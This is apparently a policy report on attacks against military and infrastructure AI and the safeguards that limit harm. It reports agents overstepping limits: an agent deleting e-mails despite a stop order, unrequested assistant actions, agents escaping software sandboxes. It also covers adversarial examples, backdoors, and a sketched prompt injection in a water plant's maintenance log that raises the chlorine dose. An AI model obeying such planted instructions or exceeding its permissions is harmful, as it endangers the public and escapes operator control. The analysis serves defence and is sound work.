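Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes several drones that can operate without a connection to a human operator. With early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a human pilot chose the target, and the guidance system could pursue it if the connection failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could use AI to adjust their flight after losing the signal. The Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, select and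 attack a target with no operator at all. That account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which examines Russian drones but serves one side in the war.

An enemy can't send false commands to a drone that accepts none after launch, so the obvious things to attack are its camera and the software that interprets the pictures. The owner can't call the drone back either, even if the software picks the wrong target.

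Armies also give their enemies unusually good access to that software, which makes adversarial examples easier to design. When an army launches thousands of AI-guided drones, some will come down in enemy territory, damaged but with their software still readable. Capturing one could help the enemy misdirect many others. Encryption and self-erasing memory can make the software harder to recover, but cheap drones may lack them.

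### Fooling target recognition

Published tests show that image-recognition software is easy to fool under some conditions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes one test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detection system on marines walking around. Eight marines then tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight. But those six days of training covered only a few people at a single site. With more varied training, the system would probably have detected the somersaulting marines, though they might then have found another way to avoid detection.

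In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental system that had learned to find a missile viewed from one angle. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles from a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Nobody had tried to deceive the system, but an enemy who learned of such a weakness could exploit it by parking its missiles at a different angle.

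Deliberate attacks can be more precise. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle in 82% of photographs, taken from many angles. They had complete access to the classifier, which was a civilian one. Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, edited aerial photographs of large aircraft and found that a pattern covering only a small part of an aircraft could hide all of it from detection software. They did not test painted aircraft, on which mud, shadows and a moving camera might spoil the effect.

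People are easy to fool as well. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that Russia's human planners had aimed at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of Ukraine's American rocket launchers.

All these tricks hide a target or create a false one, as camouflage and decoys always have. Making a weapon attack its own side is harder, because an enemy can repaint its own tanks but not its opponent's. The enemy would have to change the weapon's model or its record of where friendly forces are, perhaps through a backdoor planted before delivery or a malicious update. No published test shows an enemy doing this to a weapon in service.

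### One flaw in a whole fleet

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person corrects it. A soldier who sees a missile hit the wrong vehicle can hold back the next missile. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and every copy of it could do the same. Scharre calls the worst case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces because of hacking, enemy manipulation, a software error or a situation that nobody tested.

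Part of his evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system with a highly automated mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later another battery shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. The operators supervising the batteries had little time and trusted the system's output. No enemy interfered with either battery, so the incidents show that an automated weapon can kill its own side, but not that an enemy can make it do so on demand.

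Common-mode failure may also be more tolerable to an army than to a waterworks, because the alternative is often a drone that the enemy can jam. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army launches 1,000 drones. If people steer them by radio, jamming stops 700 and 300 hit their targets. If the drones steer themselves, 800 hit, but there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a flaw that turns those 800 against the army's own troops. Let *c* be the harm done by one turned drone, measured against the gain from one successful hit. The self-steering drones are better on average if

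0.95 × 800 − 0.05 × 800 × *c* > 300

This gives *c* < 11.5. If the flaw only made the drones crash, the second term would disappear and the self-steering drones would do better, with 760 expected hits against 300. The case for autonomy is therefore strong when the worst likely outcome is a disabled weapon, and much weaker when it is an attack on friendly troops.

An average also leaves out timing. An enemy who finds a flaw shared by a whole fleet would be foolish to reveal it in a skirmish, so the army might first learn of the flaw during its most important battle.

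In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig, who proposed the strategy of abnegation, argues that being ahead in technology is not the same as being secure. He expects complex new systems that few people understand to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and openings for sabotage, and he thinks officials take too much comfort from keeping a human in the loop. He wants the United States to treat these dangers as shared and to plan for them with its rivals as well as its allies, but he does not propose that it stop developing such systems.

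### Advice, supplies and commercial models

Most military AI does not fire weapons. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that AI shortens the time needed to find and strike a target and helps organise maintenance and supply lines. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for managing battles and choosing targets, which its chief AI officer described as an "interoperable network of AI agents".

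AI agents that help intelligence officers may be more exposed to prompt injection than those at a waterworks, because they have to read what the enemy writes, including intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts. A utility's agent mostly reads documents from its own staff and contractors. An enemy who expected military agents to read its material could plant instructions or convincing lies in it. The agent might then recommend striking an empty building, or one full of civilians, and an officer would have to catch the error. Nobody has published a confirmed case of such an attack.

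In logistics, an enemy would more likely aim to slow an army down. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, US Army Reserve officer Pleasants (2026) imagines an inspection system that passes defective parts and a maintenance model that rates a failing machine as healthy. Faults like these would look like ordinary errors and could build up for months. He also describes an attack on the software that assigns work to the computers in an AI data centre. If the software received false readings showing that the hottest machines were idle, it would send them more work until they overheated, while the average for the whole centre looked normal.

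Pleasants models his warning on Sandworm, the Russian unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. In October 2022 it opened substation breakers as missiles struck Ukrainian cities, which shows how a state might time such an attack. But the target was ordinary grid software, and Pleasants gives no example of anyone attacking a military AI system. His claim that these systems are "largely undefended" rests on his own judgement, though an older survey offers some support. The survey, cited by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress, found that three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* also calls protection "an afterthought". However, the survey figure is from before 2022 and does not describe the armed forces.

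*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, objects to military use of commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. An enemy could poison the public web text used to train them, or buy access to the same product and study it. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep military systems separate from commercial models altogether. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, also counts AI's reliance on sensitive data as a national security risk.

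A separate military model would be harder for an enemy to practice attacking. But it would still be vulnerable to prompt injection, perhaps more so than the best commercial models if it was less capable.

### Speed, numbers and rivals

The American government thinks the greater danger is adopting AI too slowly. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, partly because competitors are already using autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Military officials make three arguments for faster adoption, about speed, numbers and what rivals are doing.

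The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV reports that it describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon says that a human is currently always in the loop for critical decisions. The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles, which can arrive before a person has time to react, and warships have had automatic guns for this since around 1980. It is weaker for planning strikes on buildings, where a delay of a few minutes often does little harm.

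Numbers matter because one pilot can usually fly only one drone. In September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the armed forces with drones and robots, and said "we need both quality and quantity". The project's leaders want the command working by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Their memo says the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This is good evidence for drones but weaker evidence for autonomy, because people still fly most of them.

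Buying in bulk also makes Scharre's worry more serious, because the cheapest way to equip 100,000 drones is to install the same software in all of them. An army could buy from several suppliers and keep some drones under human control so that no single flaw would disable all the drones, but each drone would cost more.

The argument for adopting military AI because rivals are adopting it depends on the quality of the rivals' systems. If a rival's autonomous drones work well under jamming, an army without them could lose, and any comparison of benefit and harm should include the harm of losing a war. If the rival has rushed insecure systems into service, that is a reason to look for ways to deceive those systems rather than copy them. The White House memorandum partly reflects this point, since it requires secure systems as well as fast adoption.

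### The American rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

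Under the directive, anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials unless an exemption applies. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need", and a law listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification of such waivers.

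It is hard to tell how much the review does. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

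The definitions also leave gaps that an enemy could exploit. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to destroy a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the enemy could lure them towards something else. It is also unclear how the definitions apply to AI agents that only propose targets, although an officer in a hurry may simply accept them.

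The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also requires that neither an adversary nor a company be able to disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. The Pentagon can bind companies to this by contract, but it needs engineering to stop adversaries. The clause about companies followed a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. AP reports that Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against foreign sabotage, and that Anthropic sued.

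US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would stop foreign adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded systems. He gave a plausible motive for doing so: if an American drone killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would therefore need to manipulate only one weapon once, and would gain most if the result looked like an American mistake.

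Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has also required a person to review any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions in its software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models they used. These rules should make it harder to sabotage software through a coding assistant, if reviewers have time to read the code.

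KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in service. The office that helps projects follow the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the risks did not necessarily involve hacking. But an enemy could mislead a system for longer if nobody was monitoring it.

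A Senate committee has approved a command for robotic and autonomous systems that would have authority over its own operational testing, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the provision might not make it into the final law. The Army also plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal year 2028.

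### What is known of China and Russia

Much less is public about Chinese and Russian rules. Neither country is known to have published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09, and even a published rule would not prove much about practice.

The V2U is Russia's clearest step toward autonomous weapons. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about it, Russia has already used in combat a weapon that meets the American definition of autonomous. No public evidence shows that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not explicitly denied doing so.

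China says it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined the unacceptable kind so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Among other criteria, the weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, including members of the military's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a commercial model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. China may thus be taking the risk that Khlaaf and her co-authors describe. Pleasants says that Chinese doctrine prioritises disabling an enemy's decision-making networks before and during a war, which would make American decision-support systems a natural target. He infers that China is plausibly researching attacks on AI, but he has no direct evidence.

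### Nuclear command

An enemy who deceives a drone may make it destroy the wrong vehicle, but deceiving a nuclear warning system could help start a nuclear war. AI might have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or it might only interpret warnings and suggest responses to the people who decide.

In November 1979, without any AI or enemy involvement, data from a training exercise appeared on live screens at the American air-defence headquarters and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and recognised the false alarm within minutes. The check worked because the stations were separate sources of information. If an AI system combined all the data into one assessment, and officers saw only that, an enemy would only have to mislead that system to deceive them.

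The nuclear powers have said more about human control of nuclear weapons than about human control in any other military use of AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers more than the launch itself. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable commitment. It also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

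The American position has become less clear. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those critical actions. Trump's memorandum rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. But under the defence policy law for 2025, AI should not compromise the principle that a president's nuclear decisions require positive human action, and a classified annex to the new memorandum may cover the subject. The change therefore doesn't mean that the United States has handed any nuclear decision to AI.

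Other countries cannot easily check any of these promises, since no government lets outsiders inspect its nuclear command software. But a country loses very little by keeping AI out of launch authority, because a president who has minutes to decide gains almost nothing from a machine that can decide in seconds. The choice is harder for warning systems, where AI might help officers recognise a false alarm sooner but might also pass on a false warning that an enemy had designed to fool it. A commander would be safer using AI as one more source of advice, alongside radar and satellite reports that reach the officers separately.

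## How much protection do human approval, fixed limits and isolation give?

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad AI output at a water works or on a power grid by putting safeguards outside the AI, much as separate radar and satellite reports protect a commander. If these safeguards work well enough, the fourth premise of the case for keeping AI out, that safeguards leave too much of the extra harm in place, is false. A utility could then use AI before prompt injection is solved. The main candidates are one-way data transfer, least privilege, human approval, limits enforced by separate equipment, and manual fallback.

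### One-way data transfer

A one-way link lets a plant send readings to an AI system without giving the AI a route back. The strictest version, a data diode, has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other end. An attacker who controls everything at the detector's end still cannot send a signal into the plant through that fibre. CISA also accepts a looser arrangement, in which the plant's network pushes data out and the AI has no standing access. This is easier to set up, but an ordinary network connection carries replies, so the protection depends on software that may have flaws.

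The difference between software and physical isolation matters for AI agents that are good at finding flaws. OpenAI's agents broke out of software sandboxes in July 2026, but no agent, however skilled, could send data back over a link that has no return fibre.

A diode does not stop bad advice that reaches the plant through a person. In the earlier scenario of twelve towns, the assistant told operators to ignore low chlorine readings, and they could have followed that advice even with a diode in place. Malware on a USB stick also bypasses the diode.

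The main drawback of the diode is that an AI system outside the plant can't operate anything inside it, and the vendor can't repair or update the plant's software remotely. The receiver also can't request missing readings, so the sender has to repeat its readings or leave gaps in the data. A plant like Hwaseong could run its dosing model inside its own network and use the diode only for reports to head office. But someone would still have to carry in each new version of the model, which could contain a backdoor.

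### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that plans maintenance needs to read the log and write work orders, but not to change set points. If it can't change them, a hidden instruction in a repair note could make it write a false work order but not stop a pump.

Software outside an AI agent has to enforce the agent's permissions, because the agent can ignore instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting her e-mails without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

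A plant should check an AI agent's permissions every time it acts, not only at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's components can use the old authorisation to change customers' accounts.

Yan found it unreliable to let another AI model decide which commands are dangerous. A language model labeled software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. In a simulation where rules banned each kind of action in turn, relying on these labels let through 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. A water works has fairly few commands, so its engineers can avoid this problem by listing the dangerous ones themselves.

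Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its job needs, fails when the job needs a dangerous one. An agent that sets a water plant's chlorine dose must be able to change it, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can change it too. Strict permissions also take time to write and maintain, and make the agent less useful in an emergency nobody planned for.

### Human approval

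With human approval, the plant carries out the agent's command only if an operator accepts it. An operator who knows the plant may spot a strange command and can call the contractor whose note prompted it. The protection depends on how carefully the operator checks each command.

Yan asked 113 people with no software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Together, the 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. Some of these were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, the rate falls to 32%. People may have been careless because nothing real was at stake, but 18 requests are also too few to tire anyone much.

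Programmers who use coding agents see far more approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

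A better test of human approval is how many dangerous commands people stop. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that in one comparison human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it has made the classifier the default. Classifiers also miss some attacks, and Khlaaf and Milanov's disguised program got past one.

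Some users stop reviewing what agents do and approve everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompts did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

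Automation bias, as well as tiredness, can weaken human approval. It is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

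An attacker can exploit this trust. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts did worse than others in some of the nine scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

Some evidence also suggests that experts resist automation bias when they do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The evidence of bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. A water-plant operator would probably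 do better than Yan's volunteers. But an attack, unlike an ordinary software mistake, can come with a justification written to convince an expert.

Even a careful operator can miss an attack spread over several commands. An agent might ask in the morning to silence the chlorine alarm while someone cleans the probe, and in the afternoon to raise the chlorine dose for a storm. Each request is routine, but together they could let an overdose go unnoticed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot detect such a combination by approving one action at a time, and recommends showing them the combined effect. Asking for fewer, larger decisions may also help, since Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual prompts.

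What operators do after refusing a command matters as much as how many they refuse. Suppose they catch 90% of malicious commands and an attacker tries ten. If they treat each refused command as a glitch and leave the agent connected, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they disconnect the agent after the first one they catch, the chance is 10%, because the attack works only if the first command gets through.

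Human approval is too slow for some uses. If operators at Hwaseong had to approve one model decision for each of the plant's eight processes every five minutes, the models' slowest rate, they would face 2,304 requests a day. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article by a security manager in the aerospace industry, calls the human reviewer of such a system a rubber stamp. That description is fair for continuous dosing, but not for a decision such as shutting down a treatment line, which is rare and leaves time for a manual test.

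### Limits in separate equipment

A safety instrumented system has its own sensor, small controller and means of acting on the process, such as a valve or switch. At a water works, a second chlorine probe could cut power to the dosing pump whenever chlorine exceeds 4 milligrams per litre, whether the cause is a hijacked agent, a software fault or an operator's typing error.

Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at safety integrity level 2, for example, should fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. These figures describe accidental faults, but an attacker who can reprogram the safety controller can make it fail every time. The Triton attack showed that attackers can gain this kind of access. A limit gives much more protection if it is enforced by a wired relay or by a controller that nobody can reprogram over a network.

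The size of the pump can also limit the dose. The water works described earlier treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and needs 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour for a dose of 2 milligrams per litre. If the pump can deliver at most 4 kilograms an hour, nobody can push the dose above 4 milligrams per litre at that flow. But if the flow drops to 250 cubic metres an hour at night, the same pump could raise the dose to 16 milligrams per litre. The plant would need a limit that adjusts to the flow, or the cut-out with its own probe.

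Cutting off the chlorine is also dangerous, because untreated water may carry disease. A complete system would also have a lower limit, and would stop sending water to the town if the dose fell below it. The town could then use stored water while staff fixed the fault. Power grids are harder to protect this way, because disconnecting a line shifts its load to other lines.

Limits also don't prevent harm that stays inside the permitted range. Security Management describes a hypothetical agent that slightly changes how a titanium ingot cools, so that the ingot passes inspection but has weaknesses that appear only in flight. At a water works, starting and stopping a pump repeatedly could wear it out without breaking a limit on its speed. Engineers can add limits on how fast settings change, but every extra limit can also shut down a healthy plant by mistake.

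### A simple controller in reserve

A cut-out can only stop the pump, whereas runtime assurance hands control to a simpler system that keeps the plant running. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the best-known version, the Simplex design. A complex controller, which could be an AI, normally runs the process. If the process nears an unsafe state, a small monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified.

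The monitor has to switch early, because the simple controller needs time to take effect. For a chlorine limit, the switching point is

*c*ₛ = *c*ₘₐₓ − *r* × (*T* + *D*)

where *c*ₘₐₓ is the highest safe concentration, *r* is the fastest rate at which the concentration can rise, *T* is the time between checks and *D* is the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise. Suppose the limit is 4 milligrams per litre, the concentration can rise by 0.2 a minute, the monitor checks every minute and the simple controller needs four minutes. The monitor must then switch at 4 − 0.2 × 5, or 3 milligrams per litre. Below that, the AI can set any dose it likes.

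Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, both of which could pass Geer's test even if the AI could not. The design fails if they underestimate *r*, or if the monitor uses the same probe as the AI, because one false reading would then make both err. It also reduces performance somewhat, since the plant cannot use the range between 3 and 4. The design suits a tank, which changes slowly and in known ways, much better than a national grid.

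### Testing an agent's actions in simulation

Some checks work out what a command would do before allowing it. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on language-model agents trying to fix overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. When an agent proposes an action, the check tries it on a copy of the simulation and allows it only if no additional line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. Otherwise the agent has to propose something else. Each check takes at most 30 milliseconds.

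If *S* is the set of overloaded lines and *σᵢ* is the size of the overload on line *i*, with a prime for the values after the action, the rule is roughly

*S*′ ⊆ *S* and *σ*′ᵢ ≤ 1.05 × *σᵢ* for every line *i* in *S*

SiLR checks the overload on each line separately. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1. SiLR rejects the action, which leaves one line close to failure. A simpler check that accepts any drop in the total overload would allow it, because the total falls from 20 to 19.1.

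A check can also be too strict. When a check allowed an action only if it fixed everything at once, none of 120 runs fixed the grid, because each problem needed several steps. The table compares three less strict rules. The last column shows tests on grids that had voltage problems as well as overloads.

| Rule for allowing an action | Grid fully repaired, out of 120 runs | Attacks allowed that shifted overload onto one line, out of 120 | Unsafe actions allowed, out of 42,410 |
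|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all problems must not grow much | 96 | 43 | 17,200 |
| No new problem may appear | 113 | 11 | 26,817 |
| SiLR: no new problem, and none much worse | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues also ran 60 episodes in which an attacker had compromised the agent. In some, the agent received a false order from an operator to use an aggressive setting. In others, every report it received showed normal readings, or it had instructions to waste time on tiny changes. The agent never left the grid worse than if it had done nothing, and never got the checker to accept a damaged grid as repaired. With 60 episodes, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 6%. Zhou and colleagues did not count wasting time as a successful attack, although an unfixed overload can bring down a line on a real grid. SiLR has no reserve controller to take over from an agent that stalls.

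The zeros are also less surprising because the checker predicts the result of each action with the same simulation that then carries it out. Its predictions are therefore perfect, and it tests for much the same harms that the researchers counted. On a real grid, the checker would have to start from the state estimator's picture, so an attacker who could feed the estimator consistent false readings, as Liu and colleagues described, would mislead the checker too. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker can change what the agent reads but not what the checker reads. The simulation also calculates only the settled state after each action, so it would miss a dangerous swing in the first few seconds. The 5% allowance can also compound, letting an overload grow by 48% over eight steps.

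SiLR shows that a utility can use an agent's suggestions without trusting its reasoning. The utility must instead trust the simulation and its data, which engineers at least know how to test.

### Designing out the worst outcome

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory promotes cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers start with the worst physical outcomes and change the plant so that no digital command can cause them. Its value is clearest when the danger depends on quantity. Suppose a water works connects a store of 1,000 kilograms of chlorine directly to the dosing pump. An attacker who emptied it all into a 5,000-cubic-metre reservoir would produce a concentration of 200 milligrams per litre. If the pump instead drew from a small tank that staff refilled by hand with 48 kilograms each day, the same attack could produce only 9.6 milligrams per litre. That is still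 too much, but a small pump and a separate cut-out could reduce it further.

A valve that closes too quickly can send a pressure shock through a pipe and burst it, so an engineer can fit gears that make the valve close slowly whatever command it receives. The gears protect the pipe from such a shock even if an attacker has full control of the AI, the SCADA system and the PLC.

Physical limits protect only against outcomes that the engineers think of, and they cost much less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. They also do little to keep a service running. A pump that cannot overdose the water can still stop, as the one in Braham did. Telephone networks offer fewer such limits, because a bad routing instruction does its damage inside the software. Weapons are the hardest to make safe this way because they are built to destroy. An army can limit a drone's range or the time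 it stays armed, but it cannot make the warhead harmless to its own troops.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual fallback is the ability to run a service by hand, or with simple automation, after staff disconnect the AI. It can shorten an attack, whatever the attacker did to the model, but it doesn't prevent one. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours in 2015. Hwaseong's operators set the doses themselves before they had the AI, so a manual method exists there.

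Human intervention helps only if staff notice the problem and have time to respond. A town with stored water may have several hours, but a grid disturbance can be over in seconds, so the grid needs simple automation as its fallback. If fifty utilities share a compromised model, they may all need spare staff on the same day.

The staff must still know how to do the work. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automation takes over the routine tasks that give people daily practice and leaves them with the rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job. CISA also warns of lost skills but gives no measurements. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adds that a model told to look for one thing can fail to report an unexpected hazard, and that people who trust the model find it hard to notice the omission.

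Studies in aviation and medicine have tested whether people lose skills when they rely on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. They could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients could explain part of the fall.

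No similar study of water or grid operators seems to exist. If they resemble the pilots, they will remember how to set a pump but may be slower to realise that a reading is false. A plant can counter this by having operators practise running it by hand. Doing so one day a month would lose about 3% of the AI's yearly benefit, and the plant would also have to pay enough people to do it. Hwaseong has 25 employees, so finding enough people may be harder than paying their wages.

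### One command, five safeguards

Suppose an attacker uses a contractor's stolen password to edit the maintenance log of the 1,000-cubic-metre plant, adding an instruction for the plant's AI agent to raise the chlorine set point from 2 to 10 milligrams per litre after heavy rain. The agent reads the log, mistakes the instruction for a genuine procedure and prepares the command.

If the agent is in the office network behind a one-way link, the command cannot reach the plant, but the agent can still recommend the change and an operator might type it in. Inside the plant's network, the agent's permissions block the command if its job is to plan repairs, but not if its job is to manage the dose.

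The operator then sees a request for 10 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Someone who works with chlorine every day would probably refuse it. A cleverer attacker might ask for 3.5, give a convincing reason about the storm, and get approval.

The separate cut-out stops the pump soon after the concentration passes 4, so the operator's mistake in approving 10 would cause a short interruption and perhaps some wasted water. It does not react to 3.5, but that dose does little harm. An attacker who asked for almost no chlorine would get past it unless the plant also had a lower limit. Without one, staff would have to discover the problem with a hand-held test, disconnect the agent and set the dose themselves before the undertreated water left the storage tank.

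The safeguards' failure rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If 40% of malicious commands got past the operator and the cut-out independently failed once in 100 times, only 0.4% would do harm. But an intruder who took over the computer that engineers use to set up the whole plant might both falsify the operator's screen and reprogram the cut-out. A wired cut-out with its own probe therefore gives more protection than several software checks that share one password.

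None of the five safeguards makes full AI control defensible where a bad command could kill people, because full control means that no separate safeguard can stop that command. At lower levels of control, the safeguards justify different amounts of trust.

| Safeguard | Level of integration it makes defensible | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data transfer | Advice only | Operators check important advice against a measurement that did not come from the AI |
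| Least privilege | Advice only; at higher levels it needs another safeguard | Software outside the agent checks every action |
| Human approval | Action after human approval | Requests are few, operators have time to check them, and mistakes are reversible |
| Limits enforced by separate equipment | Control within those limits | The limits have their own sensor, the AI cannot change them, and the process has a safe state |
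| Manual fallback | None by itself, but necessary wherever the service depends on AI | Staff practise, and can take over before serious harm occurs |

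## What is lost by keeping AI out?

Safeguards cost money and slow an AI system down, so a utility has reason to pay for them only if the AI is worth having. In the break-even rule that worth is *B*, and it is easy to overstate. A water company that keeps AI out doesn't go back to turning every valve by hand. It uses the next best thing, which is often a conventional controller or an AI system that only gives advice. So

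*B* = value with the AI − value with the best alternative

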